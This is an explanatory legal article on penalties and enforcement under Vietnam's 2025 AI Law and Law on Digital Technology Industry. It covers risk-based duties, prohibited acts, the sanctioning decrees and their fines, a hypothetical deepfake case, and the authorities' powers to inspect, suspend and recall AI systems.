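# Penalties and enforcement powers under Vietnam's AI Law and Law on Digital Technology Industry

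## The duties that can be breached and the three kinds of liability

Vietnam regulates artificial intelligence mainly through the Law on Artificial Intelligence (No. 134/2025/QH15), or AI Law, which the National Assembly passed on 10 December 2025 and which took effect on 1 March 2026. It applies to anyone, Vietnamese or foreign, who develops, supplies or uses AI in Vietnam, except for work done purely for defence, security or cipher purposes. The Assembly had already passed the Law on Digital Technology Industry (No. 71/2025/QH15) in June 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026. That law covers the digital technology industry, semiconductors and digital assets, and it contained Vietnam's first statutory rules on AI.

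Someone who breaches the AI Law can face an administrative penalty or criminal prosecution, and in either case can also face a claim for compensation. The usual administrative penalty is a fine, but Vietnamese officials cannot impose one under a statute alone. They also need a sanctioning decree, a government decree that names the breach and sets the fine. A duty can therefore bind a company well before officials can fine it for a breach.

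### What is left of the older AI rules

Law firms disagree on how the two laws fit together. Rahmat Lim, in *Vietnam's new Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), told clients that the AI provisions of the Digital Technology Industry Law "continue to apply alongside" the new law. Baker McKenzie, in *Vietnam artificial intelligence law foundation and outlook* (2026), wrote that the new law entirely replaced the older law's general AI framework, as did Rajah & Tann Asia in *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*.

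The final articles of the AI Law mostly settle the matter against Rahmat Lim. Article 33 of the Vietnamese original, Quốc hội's (the National Assembly's) *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), repeals Chapter IV of the Digital Technology Industry Law, which was its AI chapter, along with Article 3(9), Article 4(7), Article 12(6) and point đ of Article 34(2). The government portal's English version, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has "Point d" instead. In Vietnamese lists "đ" is a separate letter that comes after "d", so someone relying on the English version would strike out the wrong point.

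The AI Law repeals only listed provisions of the Law on Digital Technology Industry, and the rest remain in force. Article 20 of the AI Law relies on the remaining provisions, since it gives AI businesses the highest incentives available under several laws, including the Law on Digital Technology Industry. The older law therefore still matters to an AI company looking for support, but the company can no longer breach an AI duty in Chapter IV of that law, because the chapter has been repealed. A decree on penalties in the digital technology industry covers a breach of an AI Law duty only if the decree lists that breach as a violation.

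### Who owes the duties

Article 3 of the AI Law has four main roles:

- A **developer** designs, builds, trains, tests or fine-tunes all or part of a system, and directly controls its technical methods, training data or parameters.
- A **provider** puts a system on the market or into use under its own name or brand, whoever built it.
- A **deployer** uses a system under its control in professional or commercial work, or to provide a service.
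- A **user** interacts directly with a system or uses its output.

One organisation can hold several roles at once. Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring model from a foreign software house and runs it under the bank's own brand. The software house is the developer, the bank is both provider and deployer, and the loan officer who reads the score is a user. Someone who uses a chatbot for private purposes is a user rather than a deployer, but users also have some duties.

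Each party's duties depend on the system's risk level. A high-risk system may cause significant harm to life, health, lawful rights and interests, public or national interests, or national security. A medium-risk system may confuse, influence or manipulate people because they do not realise that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content. All other systems are low-risk. Medium risk therefore depends on whether people may fail to recognise the AI or its output, rather than on a lesser degree of harm. An image generator can be medium-risk if people may take its pictures for real ones, even if nobody mistakes the generator for a human. Under Article 9, classification also depends on the sector, the range of users and the scale of the system's effects, and the Prime Minister issues a list of high-risk systems.

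### The duties most open to breach

Articles 10 to 14 contain most of what a company can get wrong.

| Article | Provider's duties | Deployer's duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10: classification | Classify the system before use; for medium and high risk, prepare a dossier and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology | Keep the system safe and intact; work with the provider to reclassify it after changes that add risk |
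| 11: transparency | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI; put machine-readable marks on AI-made audio, images and video | Tell the public when AI-made or AI-edited content could mislead; label imitations of real people and events |
| 12: serious incidents | Fix, suspend or recall the system urgently, and notify the authorities | Record and report the incident; help with the fix |
| 13: conformity assessment | Have a high-risk system assessed before use and again after significant changes | No separate duty, but the assessment is a condition of use |
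| 14: high-risk management | Manage risks and data quality; keep technical files and logs; design for human oversight; answer to the authorities | Stay within the system's purpose and risk level; protect data; keep human intervention possible; answer to the authorities |

The first row matters most because providers classify their own systems. A provider that wrongly classifies a high-risk system as low-risk skips the notification, the conformity assessment and all of Article 14, and may go unnoticed until something prompts a check. A provider that cannot determine the risk level may ask the Ministry for guidance based on its technical file. Notifications go through the one-stop portal, the Ministry's website for risk notifications, incident reports and published enforcement results. Low-risk systems need no notification.

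The transparency duties differ by type of content. Providers must put machine-readable marks on audio, images and video, but not on text. Deployers must tell the public that text is AI-written only where it could mislead people about whether an event or person is authentic. Films and other creative works that imitate real people or events also need labels, though the maker may place them so that they do not spoil the work.

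A "serious incident" includes an event that risks significant harm, so a near miss can count. Developers share the provider's duties for these incidents, and users share the deployer's. Article 12 sets no deadline in hours or days and leaves the reporting rules to the Government.

Conformity assessment checks whether a high-risk system meets the requirements of Article 14. Only a registered or recognised outside body can assess systems that the Prime Minister lists for mandatory certification. For any other high-risk system, the provider may assess the system itself or hire such a body. Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a legal contact point in Vietnam. If their system is on the mandatory certification list, they also need a commercial presence or an authorised representative there.

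Answering to the authorities under Article 14 means explaining a system's purpose, main types of input data, risk controls and how it generally works, but not disclosing source code, detailed algorithms or model parameters. Users of high-risk systems must follow the operating instructions, report incidents to the deployer and not tamper with the system's functions. For medium-risk systems, Article 15 mainly requires transparency and explanations during inspections or when there are signs of trouble. For low-risk systems, it requires only explanations when someone's rights are affected or there are signs of illegality.

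Articles 9 to 14 each leave details to the Government, and Baker McKenzie warned early on that many points in the law were vague. These gaps affect penalties. For example, the statute alone does not establish what format a machine-readable mark should have, so nobody can tell from it whether a provider has used the wrong one.

### Prohibited acts

Separately from these duties, Article 7 bans certain conduct outright, whatever the system's risk level. LuatVietnam's *06 prohibited acts in artificial intelligence activities from March 1, 2026* divides it into six groups:

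1. Exploiting or hijacking AI systems to break the law or infringe other people's rights.
2. Developing, supplying or using AI for four purposes: acts that other laws already prohibit; deliberate and systematic deception with simulated people or events that does serious harm; exploiting vulnerable groups, such as children or people with disabilities, to cause harm; and fake content that could seriously endanger national security or public order.
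3. Using data for AI in breach of the laws on data, personal data, intellectual property or cybersecurity.
4. Obstructing, disabling or distorting human oversight of AI systems.
5. Hiding information that must be public, or removing or falsifying mandatory labels and warnings.
6. Using AI research, testing or evaluation as a cover for illegal acts.

The thresholds in the second group differ. The ban covers a deceptive simulation of a real person only if the deception is deliberate, systematic and seriously harmful, whereas fake content that touches national security or public order need only be capable of serious harm.

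The groups also differ in how far they depend on other legislation. A company that trains a model on unlawfully collected personal data breaches both Article 7 and data protection law, so officials can look for a fine under data protection law. The fourth group concerns oversight mechanisms that the AI Law itself created, and no other law obviously provides a fine for breaches of these duties.

### Administrative, criminal and civil liability

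Article 29 of the AI Law covers violations and compensation. In LuatVietnam's English text, *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025), a violator faces administrative sanctions or criminal liability "depending on the nature, severity, and consequences of the violation". If the violation caused damage, the violator also owes compensation under civil law.

Administrative liability means that an official, not a criminal court, imposes the penalty. It suits breaches such as a late notification or a missing label.

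The AI Law creates no criminal offences and sets no prison terms, so prosecutors have to find an offence in the Penal Code that fits the conduct. For example, someone who clones a relative's voice to obtain money could face a fraud charge, with AI as the means of committing the fraud. Forgetting to file a classification dossier, however, does not resemble an ordinary crime.

Civil liability for high-risk systems does not require a breach. If such a system causes damage even though everyone managed, operated and used it correctly, "the deployer must be responsible for compensating the damaged person", in LuatVietnam's translation of Article 29(2). For example, if a hospital correctly uses a properly assessed high-risk diagnostic system and the system still harms a patient, the hospital, rather than the company that built the system, must compensate the patient.

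The two English translations differ on when the hospital can then recover the money from the provider or developer. VGP's version makes the deployer's request for reimbursement "subject to any agreement between the parties", which suggests a general right that a contract may limit. LuatVietnam's version allows the request "if there is an agreement between the parties", which matches the Vietnamese (*nếu có thỏa thuận giữa các bên*). Under that wording, a deployer whose contract doesn't provide for reimbursement cannot rely on Article 29 to get its money back. Deployers of high-risk systems would therefore benefit from negotiating a reimbursement clause before they sign. The law also encourages, but does not require, providers and deployers to take out liability insurance.

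The deployer is exempt from liability in only two cases. The first is when the damage is entirely the injured person's intentional fault, so carelessness would not be enough. The second is force majeure or an emergency, unless another law provides otherwise. If an outsider hacks or hijacks an AI system, the outsider owes the compensation, but a deployer or provider whose fault allowed the intrusion is jointly liable.

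None of this civil liability needs a sanctioning decree. An injured person can rely on Article 29 and the civil law directly.

### Why a fine needs a decree

The 2012 Law on Handling of Administrative Violations governs administrative penalties in every field. *Nghị định số 61/2026/NĐ-CP* (2026), a Government decree on equipment for detecting violations, lists seven later laws that amended the 2012 law. Under the 2012 law, officials may penalise an act only if legislation defines it as an administrative violation, and the Government writes those definitions in decrees for each field.

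Decree 401/2026, for the digital technology industry, is a recent example. According to *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026), a report in the Government's online newspaper, Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, the decree lists the violations and sets the type and level of penalty and the remedial measures for each. It also specifies who may be penalised, which officials may impose fines and up to what amount, and who may draw up the record of a violation. One listed violation is deliberately and unlawfully obstructing someone's research, design or testing of software. To fine a company, an official has to match its conduct to a listed violation. The decree's fines apply from 22 December 2026, according to Báo Văn Hóa's *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026).

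Separate decrees cover neighbouring fields. Decree 330/2026, described in Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Mức xử phạt vi phạm hành chính* (2026), covers cybersecurity and personal data, so it is relevant to the third group of prohibited acts. Decree 415/2026 covers science, technology and technology transfer. Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Quy định về xử phạt vi phạm quy định trong cơ chế* (2026) describes its penalties for breaking the rules of regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new technology. This decree may well apply to AI sandboxes, because Article 21 of the AI Law places them under the general law on science, technology and innovation.

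Under Article 29(5), the Government sets the details of administrative sanctions for breaches of the AI Law's own duties. The article refers to violations "caused by AI systems", which is odd because some violations, such as a missing notification, are caused by a company. The wording probably matters little, since Article 29(1) already makes any breach of the law punishable and the Government has a general power to define violations.

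A decree can attach three types of consequence to a violation:

- The **main penalty** is normally a warning or a fine, and each violation gets only one.
- A **supplementary sanction** comes on top of the main penalty. Typical ones are the loss of a licence for a fixed time, suspension of operations for a fixed time, and confiscation of the items involved. The general law also allows a decree to use these as main penalties.
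- A **remedial measure** is an order to undo the effects, for instance by correcting false information, recalling a product or handing over illegal gains. It is not a punishment, and officials can sometimes order it alone, such as when the time limit for a fine has run out.

If a business posts an unlabelled deepfake, a decree might combine a fine with a three-month suspension of its operations and an order to take the video down. This suspension punishes the business and is separate from the authorities' power under the AI Law to halt a dangerous AI system.

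### Systems already in use before March 2026

Many systems do not yet have to comply. For systems that were in operation before 1 March 2026, Article 35 gives providers and deployers an extra 18 months in healthcare, education and finance, and 12 months in every other sector. Baker McKenzie puts the deadlines at 1 September 2027 and 1 March 2027 respectively, so both periods are still running in December 2026. Systems that first went into operation on or after 1 March 2026 get no extra time.

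Older systems may keep running in the meantime unless the authorities find a risk of serious harm and order a halt. Article 35 has no rule for an old system that its provider has since rebuilt, so it is unclear when an updated model becomes a new system.

The extra time is for "compliance obligations", a phrase that fits the duties in Articles 10 to 14 much better than the bans in Article 7. According to LuatVietnam, the bans on all six groups of prohibited acts apply from 1 March 2026, and a company with an older system would be unwise to assume it has longer. Article 35 does not mention compensation either, so a deployer could have to pay for harm from an old high-risk system while it still has months left to make that system comply.

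## The fines that apply to AI breaches

As of early December 2026, none of the duties in the AI Law appears to carry a fine. Several sanctioning decrees from 2026 can still apply to a company that uses AI, but mostly for conduct that would be punishable even if no AI were involved, such as spreading false information, misusing personal data or cheating on a subsidy application.

### Decree 401 on the digital technology industry

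The decree closest to AI is Decree 401/2026, which the Government issued on 4 November 2026. *Tất cả người dân trên cả nước chú ý quy định* (Thái Hà, 2026), a summary on the news site Soha, confirms the effective date of 22 December. Lecourrier.vn's *Amendes jusqu'à 200 millions de dôngs dans le secteur des technologies numériques* (2026) gives 22 November, which is probably an error. Officials normally apply the rules in force when an act took place, so the decree should not apply to conduct that ended before it took effect.

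The maximum fine is VND 100 million (about US$3,800) for an individual and VND 200 million (about US$7,600) for an organisation. According to Thái Hà, the decree's fine ranges are for organisations, and individuals pay half. The maximums support this, since the highest range goes up to VND 200 million, which only an organisation can be fined. The individual amounts below are half the reported ranges.

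| Violation | Organisation (VND million) | Individual (VND million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking the rules on supplying, updating or sharing data with the digital technology industry database | 10–60 | 5–30 |
| Deliberately obstructing lawful work in the industry, or deliberately helping others to commit prohibited acts | 90–140 | 45–70 |
| Cheating in the application file of an innovative start-up project | 90–140 | 45–70 |
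| Using digital products or services to commit prohibited acts | 140–170 | 70–85 |
| Cheating to obtain incentives for major projects | 150–200 | 75–100 |
| Exploiting the industry's activities to harm national interests, security, public order, people's rights, health or life | 170–200 | 85–100 |

The first violation, failing to supply data to the digital technology industry database, is easy to confuse with a breach of the AI Law. That database is separate from the one-stop portal and from the national database on AI systems, which Article 8 of the AI Law created. A provider that never notifies the Ministry about a high-risk system does not commit the first violation by that omission alone.

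The rule against helping others commit prohibited acts covers supplying, transferring, distributing, leasing or licensing digital products and services. It requires intent, so a firm that rents out a voice-cloning service knowing that a customer will use it for a prohibited act could fall within this band. A firm should not fall within it merely because a stranger misuses its ordinary product.

AI appears by name in only one of the violations that Thái Hà and Lecourrier.vn describe. That violation is using false information or fraudulent documents to apply for incentives for major projects, which include large AI data centres. The fine applies only if the conduct is not serious enough for criminal prosecution. The lower band for start-ups protects support from local budgets and from the state's development programme for the industry. Both rules protect public money and do not concern how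 safely the resulting AI system works.

### Whether Decree 401 punishes breaches of the AI Law

Judging by the violations reported so far, Decree 401 enforces the Digital Technology Industry Law and not the AI Law. None of them is a failure to classify a system, label its output, report an incident or carry out a conformity assessment. The news reports are selective, so the decree could contain an AI violation that they leave out. Báo Văn Hóa tagged its article with a phrase meaning "penalties for AI violations", which is weak evidence that it does, but the tag could just as well refer to the data-centre rule or be there to attract searches.

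It is harder to tell whether Decree 401's fine of VND 140–170 million for using digital products or services to commit "prohibited acts" covers the acts banned by the AI Law. An AI system is software, and Article 7 of the AI Law has its own list of prohibited acts. If the fine covered that list, it would apply to all six groups of banned acts.

The narrower reading looks stronger. Báo Điện tử Chính phủ described the violations in this part of the decree as breaches of the rules on prohibited acts "in the digital technology industry". That phrase fits the Law on Digital Technology Industry much better than the AI Law, a later statute on a different subject. Officials may punish only violations that a decree defines, which is another reason not to read an unclear phrase as covering the AI Law's bans.

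The band is also a fallback, but the two summaries differ on when it applies. According to Thái Hà, it applies when the conduct does not reach the level for a penalty under other specialised rules. The absence of an AI fine would then support using the band. According to Lecourrier.vn, it applies only when the conduct does not fall under another specialised law. The AI Law might count as such a law, and would then rule out the band even though it sets no fine itself.

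Even on the broader reading, the fine band would mainly apply to breaches of the bans in Article 7. A provider that forgot to notify the Ministry would have breached a duty under Article 10 but would not have committed a prohibited act.

The Government could most naturally fill the gap with a separate decree on AI sanctions under Article 29(5) of the AI Law. It does not appear to have issued one, or published a draft, by early December 2026. It has issued Decree 142/2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes this decree as implementing the AI Law for all providers, developers, deployers and users from 1 May 2026. An implementing decree of this kind normally explains how to comply and does not set fines.

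### Other decrees that can reach AI conduct

**False content on social media.** Decree 174/2026 covers post, telecommunications, radio frequencies, electronic transactions and information technology. The Government issued it on 15 May 2026 to replace earlier rules, according to VCI Legal's *Decree No. 174/2026/ND-CP prescribing penalties for administrative violations* (2026). It took effect on 1 July 2026.

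The decree's most useful provision for AI-made content concerns social media. SGGP's *Vietnam to hike fines for social media violations under new decree* reports fines of VND 20–30 million for using social media to provide or share fake, false, distorted or defamatory information, or content that harms an organisation's reputation or a person's honour and dignity. VNA's *Vietnam sets fines up to 50 million VND for fake news* reports fines of up to VND 50 million (about US$1,900) for sharing fabricated or false information. The decree has 117 articles, so the two figures may apply to different violations.

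The decree applies to foreign organisations and individuals as well as Vietnamese ones. The social media provision treats false content the same whether a person or a machine made it, so a post that falsely accuses a restaurant of poisoning its customers is punishable even if AI wrote it. An accurate AI-written post is not punishable under this provision, even if it lacks a notice that the AI Law requires.

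**Personal data and cybersecurity.** Decree 330/2026 is dated 19 August 2026 (LuatVietnam, *Decree 330/2026/ND-CP sanctioning administrative violations in cybersecurity and personal data protection*, 2026). It is the most likely source of a fine when a company trains AI on unlawfully collected personal data.

The Law on Personal Data Protection, in force since 1 January 2026, caps fines on organisations at VND 3 billion for most violations, 15 times the ceiling in Decree 401. The cap is ten times the proceeds for buying or selling personal data, and 5% of the previous year's revenue for unlawful transfers abroad. The fine for a particular violation may be far lower. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins advised companies to reassess their compliance, noting that they had had more than three years to prepare since the 2023 data protection decree.

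Decree 330 may also set a fine for false content made with AI, since Vietnamese cybersecurity law deals with false information online. If so, the fine would be for the falsehood or impersonation, not for a missing AI label.

Another decree, 363/2026, sets penalties for breaches of the 2024 Law on Data. It took effect on 11 November 2026, according to Andersen's *Law Digest 2026* (2026), and excludes violations covered by the separate cybersecurity decree. Together, Decrees 330 and 363 let officials punish much of the unlawful data use that Article 7(3) bans.

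The Government issued Decree 415/2026 on 19 November 2026. Báo Điện tử Chính phủ reports that the maximum fine is VND 50 million for individuals and VND 100 million for organisations. Household businesses pay at the individual rate. The decree also covers foreign companies' branches and representative offices. A company that breaks the rules of a regulatory sandbox can be fined up to VND 100 million if its testing has serious consequences.

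The AI Law gives companies a reason to enter sandboxes, because authorities may use trial results to recognise a conformity assessment or reduce a company's other duties. But a company that enters one also becomes subject to rules that already carry fines. Suppose two firms test similar delivery robots, one inside a sandbox and one outside, and both firms' robots injure pedestrians. Officials could fine the first firm under Decree 415 for breaking its trial conditions. The other firm has no trial conditions to break, so officials would have to look for a violation in another field, such as road traffic.

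The effective dates of Decrees 330 and 415 are less clear than those of the other decrees. Decrees 174, 363 and 401 took effect 47 to 53 days after the Government issued them. If the same gap applies to the other two, Decree 330 took effect in early October 2026 and Decree 415 will take effect in early January 2027.

### AI Law duties with no fine of their own

The table below compares the AI Law's main duties and bans with the fines described above. "None known" means that no reported violation matches the breach.

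| AI Law provision | Fine available under another decree |
| --- | --- |
| Article 10: classifying a system, preparing the dossier and notifying the Ministry | None known |
| Article 11: telling people about AI, marking and labelling content | None known for the missing notice, mark or label; Decree 174 if the content is false or defamatory |
| Article 12: fixing and reporting serious incidents | None known, unless the incident also breaks cybersecurity or data protection rules |
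| Article 13: conformity assessment | None known |
| Article 14: risk management, technical files, logs, human oversight and foreign providers' local contacts | None known, except for failures that also break data rules |
| Article 15: explaining medium- and low-risk systems to authorities | None known |
| Article 7(1) and (2): illegal uses, serious deception, exploiting vulnerable people and dangerous fake content | Depends on the act; Decree 174 for false content on social media, and possibly Decree 401 |
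| Article 7(3): unlawful use of data | Decrees 330 and 363, and intellectual property rules |
| Article 7(4): disabling human oversight | None known |
| Article 7(5): hiding mandatory information or removing labels | None known, unless Decree 401 covers AI bans |
| Article 7(6): using research or testing as a cover for illegal acts | Depends on the underlying act; Decree 415 if it breaks sandbox rules |

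The gaps in penalties are widest for duties that are new to Vietnamese law, such as risk classification and conformity assessment of AI systems, which no earlier penalty rules cover. Defamation and misuse of personal data were already punishable before the AI Law, and the decrees for those fields still apply.

Misclassification is the clearest example of an AI breach with no known fine. Suppose a provider sells software that ranks job applicants, knows it is high-risk and declares it low-risk. Under Article 10(6), authorities that discover a dishonest declaration must require reclassification, more documents or a temporary halt to the system's use, and must also handle the matter "in accordance with the law", in VGP's translation. That would normally mean a fine, but no known decree sets one. If the same provider lied to obtain incentives for a large AI data centre, it would face a fine of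 VND 150–200 million under Decree 401.

The gap may not protect companies permanently. Decrees 401 and 415 both distinguish violations that have ended from those still under way, and a future AI decree would probably do the same. A provider that still has not notified the Ministry when the decree takes effect could be fined for the continuing omission. A company would be much harder to punish for a single unlabelled video it had deleted months earlier.

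### Example: an unlabelled video of a real person

Suppose a property company in Hanoi uses an AI video tool that first went into operation in June 2026, so the extra time for older systems does not apply. A local journalist has criticised the company's building projects. In January 2027 the company posts a clip on its Facebook page in which she appears to admit taking bribes. The tool copied her face and voice, the confession is invented, and the clip has no label.

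The company is a deployer. It breaches Article 11(4) of the AI Law, which covers imitations of real people, because it left off the label. It also breaches Article 11(3) because it has not told the public that AI made a clip that could mislead them. If the tool failed to put a machine-readable mark on the video, the tool's provider is also in breach. None of these breaches has a known fine.

The invented confession is punishable under Decree 174 because the company used social media to share false and defamatory information about the journalist. The fine would be VND 20–30 million according to SGGP, or up to VND 50 million according to VNA. Officials would need to prove only that the content was false or harmed her honour, not that the company used AI.

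The journalist's face and voice are personal data if they identify her, so the company may have committed a violation under Decree 330 by processing them without her consent. Publishing a false accusation is a separate act, so officials could punish both. Under Vietnam's general law on administrative violations, officials can punish a single violation only once, but someone who commits several can receive a penalty for each.

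Decree 401 is a less likely basis for a fine. To use the VND 140–170 million band, an official would have to accept that the decree's "prohibited acts" include those in the AI Law and that leaving off a label amounts to "concealing" mandatory information under Article 7(5). Both steps are doubtful. The clip also does not easily fit the AI Law's ban on deceptive simulations, because the ban requires systematic deception and serious harm, and the company posted only one clip. The accusation itself already has a penalty under Decree 174, so the fallback band should not apply to it.

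The top band, VND 170–200 million, applies only if the company exploits "digital technology industry" activities to harm someone's rights. A property company posting on Facebook is probably outside that industry, though a studio that makes digital content for a living would more easily fall within it. If the property company had hired such a studio, and the studio knew what the clip was for, an official could also consider the VND 90–140 million band for deliberately helping with a prohibited act, provided Decree 401 recognises that act as prohibited.

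Decree 415 has no role unless the company made the clip as part of a sandbox trial.

If the company had clearly labelled the clip as AI-made, it would have met its labelling duty but could still face the Decree 174 fine, because a labelled video can still spread a defamatory accusation. If the clip had instead shown the journalist wishing viewers a happy new year, with no label and no damage to her reputation, the company would still have breached the labelling duty. Officials might have a case over the use of her face and voice, or over the fake greeting as false information, but there is no known fine for the missing label.

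## Inspection, suspension and recall of AI systems

The AI Law lets officials check an AI system and order a company to stop using it. Neither power depends on a sanctioning decree, so officials can already halt a misclassified system even though no known fine applies to that error.

### What triggers a check

Under Article 10(5), the type of check depends on the system's risk level:

- **High-risk:** officials check the system periodically and whenever there are signs of a violation.
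- **Medium-risk:** officials rely on reports, sample checks or an assessment by an independent organisation.
- **Low-risk:** officials check after an incident or complaint, or when safety requires it, and must not create unnecessary obligations.

The law does not define "periodically". Providers classify their own systems, so one that understates the risk is less likely to be checked. A provider that declares medium risk notifies the Ministry of Science and Technology, which can compare the notification with the facts, but a provider that declares low risk files nothing.

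Decree 142/2026, which implements the AI Law, makes some wrong declarations easier to spot. According to VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026), the decree treats a system as high-risk if it appears on the Prime Minister's list. The Government was still consulting on that list in May 2026, and the Prime Minister has since issued it as Decision 33/2026. An official can now check a system against the list instead of arguing about whether it "may cause significant harm", the test in the AI Law. But a dangerous system missing from the list may escape the high-risk rules, because its provider can point to the decree.

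The decree also makes providers legally responsible for the accuracy of their classifications. They must review their risk assessments after changes to the system's core, after incidents and when a regulator asks in writing. An official can therefore require a review without first visiting the provider. The decree can also require reclassification when a new purpose adds risk, for example if a school begins using a tutoring chatbot to grade entrance exams.

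Providers had to notify the Ministry through the one-stop portal, but VCI Legal reported in May that the portal was not yet running. It opened on 28 August 2026, almost six months after the AI Law took effect. Officials would struggle to blame a provider for failing to use the portal before then, but a provider that still has not notified has a much weaker excuse.

The marking and labelling duties did not depend on the portal, and VCI Legal says they applied from 1 May 2026 with no grace period. This seems to conflict with Article 35 of the AI Law, which gives older systems extra time. A statute outranks a decree in Vietnam, so the provider of an older system has a good argument that the extra time still applies. Labelling anyway would be safer.

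### What a company must hand over

The provider of a high-risk system must supply its technical files and operating logs when a check requires them. It must also explain how the system works, but only in functional terms. The deployer explains how it runs the system, controls risks and handles incidents.

A functional description of a credit-scoring system might state that the system uses income and repayment history to estimate the chance of default, and that a loan officer reviews every refusal. The description would not need to include the formula or the weight of each factor. Article 14's exemption for source code, detailed algorithms and parameters also covers business and technological secrets, and Article 15 gives providers of medium-risk systems the same protection. Article 15 does not list these exemptions for low-risk systems, but Article 31 limits every request for information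 to what is necessary and proportionate.

In Quốc hội's Vietnamese text, Article 28 requires the people and organisations concerned to provide technical files, logs, training data and "other necessary information" when officials are trying to establish the cause of a violation or incident, or who was responsible. Training data is a substantial addition, because Articles 14 and 15 mention only types of input data.

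It is less clear whether "other necessary information" could include source code. Article 28 does not repeat the exemption for code, although it requires any handover to comply with the laws on data protection, intellectual property and state secrets. Article 31 requires officials to keep the information they receive confidential and lists source code and algorithms among the examples, which suggests the drafters expected officials to receive code at least sometimes, perhaps from companies that volunteer it. The better reading is probably that a provider can refuse to hand over code, since Articles 14 and 15 expressly protect it and Article 28 does not mention it. A provider has less chance of withholding training data, which Article 28 names, but it could ask officials to narrow the request or inspect the data securely.

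Officials can also ask for evidence of the conformity assessment. VCI Legal describes the procedure in Decree 142 as follows:

1. The provider classifies the system and prepares the initial technical documentation.
2. The provider assesses the system itself or uses an assessment organisation.
3. The provider compiles the results into a dossier and publishes them on the one-stop portal.
4. Once the system is in use, the provider keeps monitoring its risks. A significant change to its functions or data sources, or an incident, triggers a new assessment.

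An official can therefore look for a high-risk system's assessment results on the portal before contacting the company. Missing results would be a sign of a violation, which is enough to justify a check under Article 10(5).

### How the authorities can stop a system

| Legal basis | What triggers it | What officials can order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Law, Article 10(6) | A wrong or dishonest classification | Reclassification, more documents or suspension of use |
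| AI Law, Article 12(3) | A serious incident | Suspension, recall or reassessment |
| A sanctioning decree | A listed violation that carries this sanction | Suspension of operations for a fixed time |
| AI Law, Article 21(3) | A risk to safety, security or people's rights during a sandbox trial | A pause or end to the trial |
| AI Law, Article 35(2) | A risk of serious harm from an older system that still has extra time to comply | Suspension or permanent shutdown |

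**Suspension after a wrong classification.** Article 10(6) covers dishonest declarations and any discrepancy that officials find in a check. Officials do not have to prove that the provider lied, and nobody needs to have been harmed. They can choose a milder order, such as a request for missing documents, and the law does not specify when they should suspend instead. Article 10(6) does not mention recall.

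After a serious incident, the developer and provider must act before officials do. Once they have notified the authorities, officials verify the incident and can order a suspension, recall or reassessment of the system if they consider it necessary. The law does not define "recall". Recalling software on a hospital's own computers would presumably mean removing or replacing the installed copies, while switching off access might be enough for an online service.

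Decree 142 adds a reporting deadline, which the AI Law lacks. According to VCI Legal, the provider must promptly record a serious incident, take the necessary measures and formally report to the authorities within 72 hours. VCI Legal describes serious incidents as those that cause loss of life, property damage or significant privacy violations. A near miss can also count under the AI Law, so a provider would be unwise not to report one. The 72-hour limit applies to the report, so a provider that leaves a dangerous system running for three days while writing it would still breach its duty to act urgently.

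Officials can impose suspension as a supplementary penalty only if a sanctioning decree prescribes it for the violation. The Ministry's draft decree on the digital technology industry allowed suspensions of up to 24 months, according to index.vn's *Draft regulation proposes maximum administrative fines of up to 200 million VND*. The draft decree also allowed officials to revoke licences, confiscate goods and expel foreign nationals.

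It is unclear whether the final version, Decree 401/2026, kept those terms. Báo Điện tử Chính phủ reports that the decree sets the type of penalty for each violation, but its coverage is mostly about fines. The draft's 24 months is the maximum under the 2012 Law on Handling of Administrative Violations, so Decree 401 could have shortened the period but not extended it. The 2012 law also allows suspension only for violations that cause, or could actually cause, serious consequences for life, health, the environment or public order. Decree 401 does not appear to cover the duties in the AI Law, so its suspensions probably cannot be imposed for a missed notification or conformity assessment.

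A punitive suspension has an end date, but Articles 10 and 12 set no maximum period for a safety suspension, so a company should expect to stay offline until it has corrected the problem and satisfied the authorities. The AI Law has no appeal procedure of its own, so a company has to use the general rules on complaints and administrative lawsuits.

No known fine in the AI field covers a company that ignores an order to stop running its software. Officials might rely on Vietnam's public order rules, which penalise people who obstruct officials on duty, but those rules were not written for a company that simply leaves its software running.

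### Who may inspect and who may fine

Article 30 makes the Ministry of Science and Technology the lead national authority for AI. Other ministries work with it in their own fields, so the Ministry of Health would normally be involved in a case about diagnostic software. Provincial People's Committees (the provincial governments) manage AI locally.

Vietnamese law distinguishes an inspection (*thanh tra*), which a specialised inspectorate carries out, from a check (*kiểm tra*) by the authority that manages a field. Article 28 of the AI Law provides for both. The distinction became more important on 1 July 2025, when a new Law on Inspection abolished most ministries' inspectorates. The Government Inspectorate took over most of their work at national level, and provincial inspectorates replaced those of local departments. The police and the army were among the few bodies that kept their own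 inspectorates. The Ministry of Science and Technology can still check AI companies under Article 28(2), but a formal inspection would now normally fall to the Government Inspectorate or a provincial one.

The reform also required the Government to reassign fining powers, because some of the posts that held them no longer existed. Vietnam abolished its district governments on the same day, so district chairs could no longer impose fines. Decree 189/2025 set out which posts have fining powers under the new structure, and decrees for individual fields apply those powers to violations in each field. For the digital technology industry, Báo Thanh tra's *Thẩm quyền xử phạt của thanh tra* (2026) reports that Decree 401 specifies the inspectors' powers.

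Several general rules limit what each official can do:

- **Field:** inspectors and police officers can fine only for violations in the fields they manage. Chairs of People's Committees can fine in any field within their area.
- **Amount:** each post has a maximum fine. A provincial chair can impose the highest fine available in a field, while a commune chair has a lower limit.
- **Fine band:** the official's limit must cover the top of the band for the violation. Suppose an inspector can fine organisations up to VND 100 million and finds a violation with a band of VND 90–140 million. The inspector cannot impose even a VND 95 million fine and must pass the case to someone with a higher limit.

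The person who records a violation may also lack the power to impose a fine for it. For example, a Ministry official could record what happened during an inspection and send the file to someone else for a decision.

The police matter most in AI cases that involve cybersecurity or personal data, because the Ministry of Public Security manages both fields. The ministry also has a direct role in AI sandboxes. According to VCI Legal, Decree 142 has three levels of trial, and the ministry appraises and confirms trials at the third. Third-level trials include those of systems that process sensitive personal data or state secrets, or that connect directly to information infrastructure critical to national security. Confirmation does not license a company to sell the system, and any relief from the AI Law's duties covers only the approved trial.

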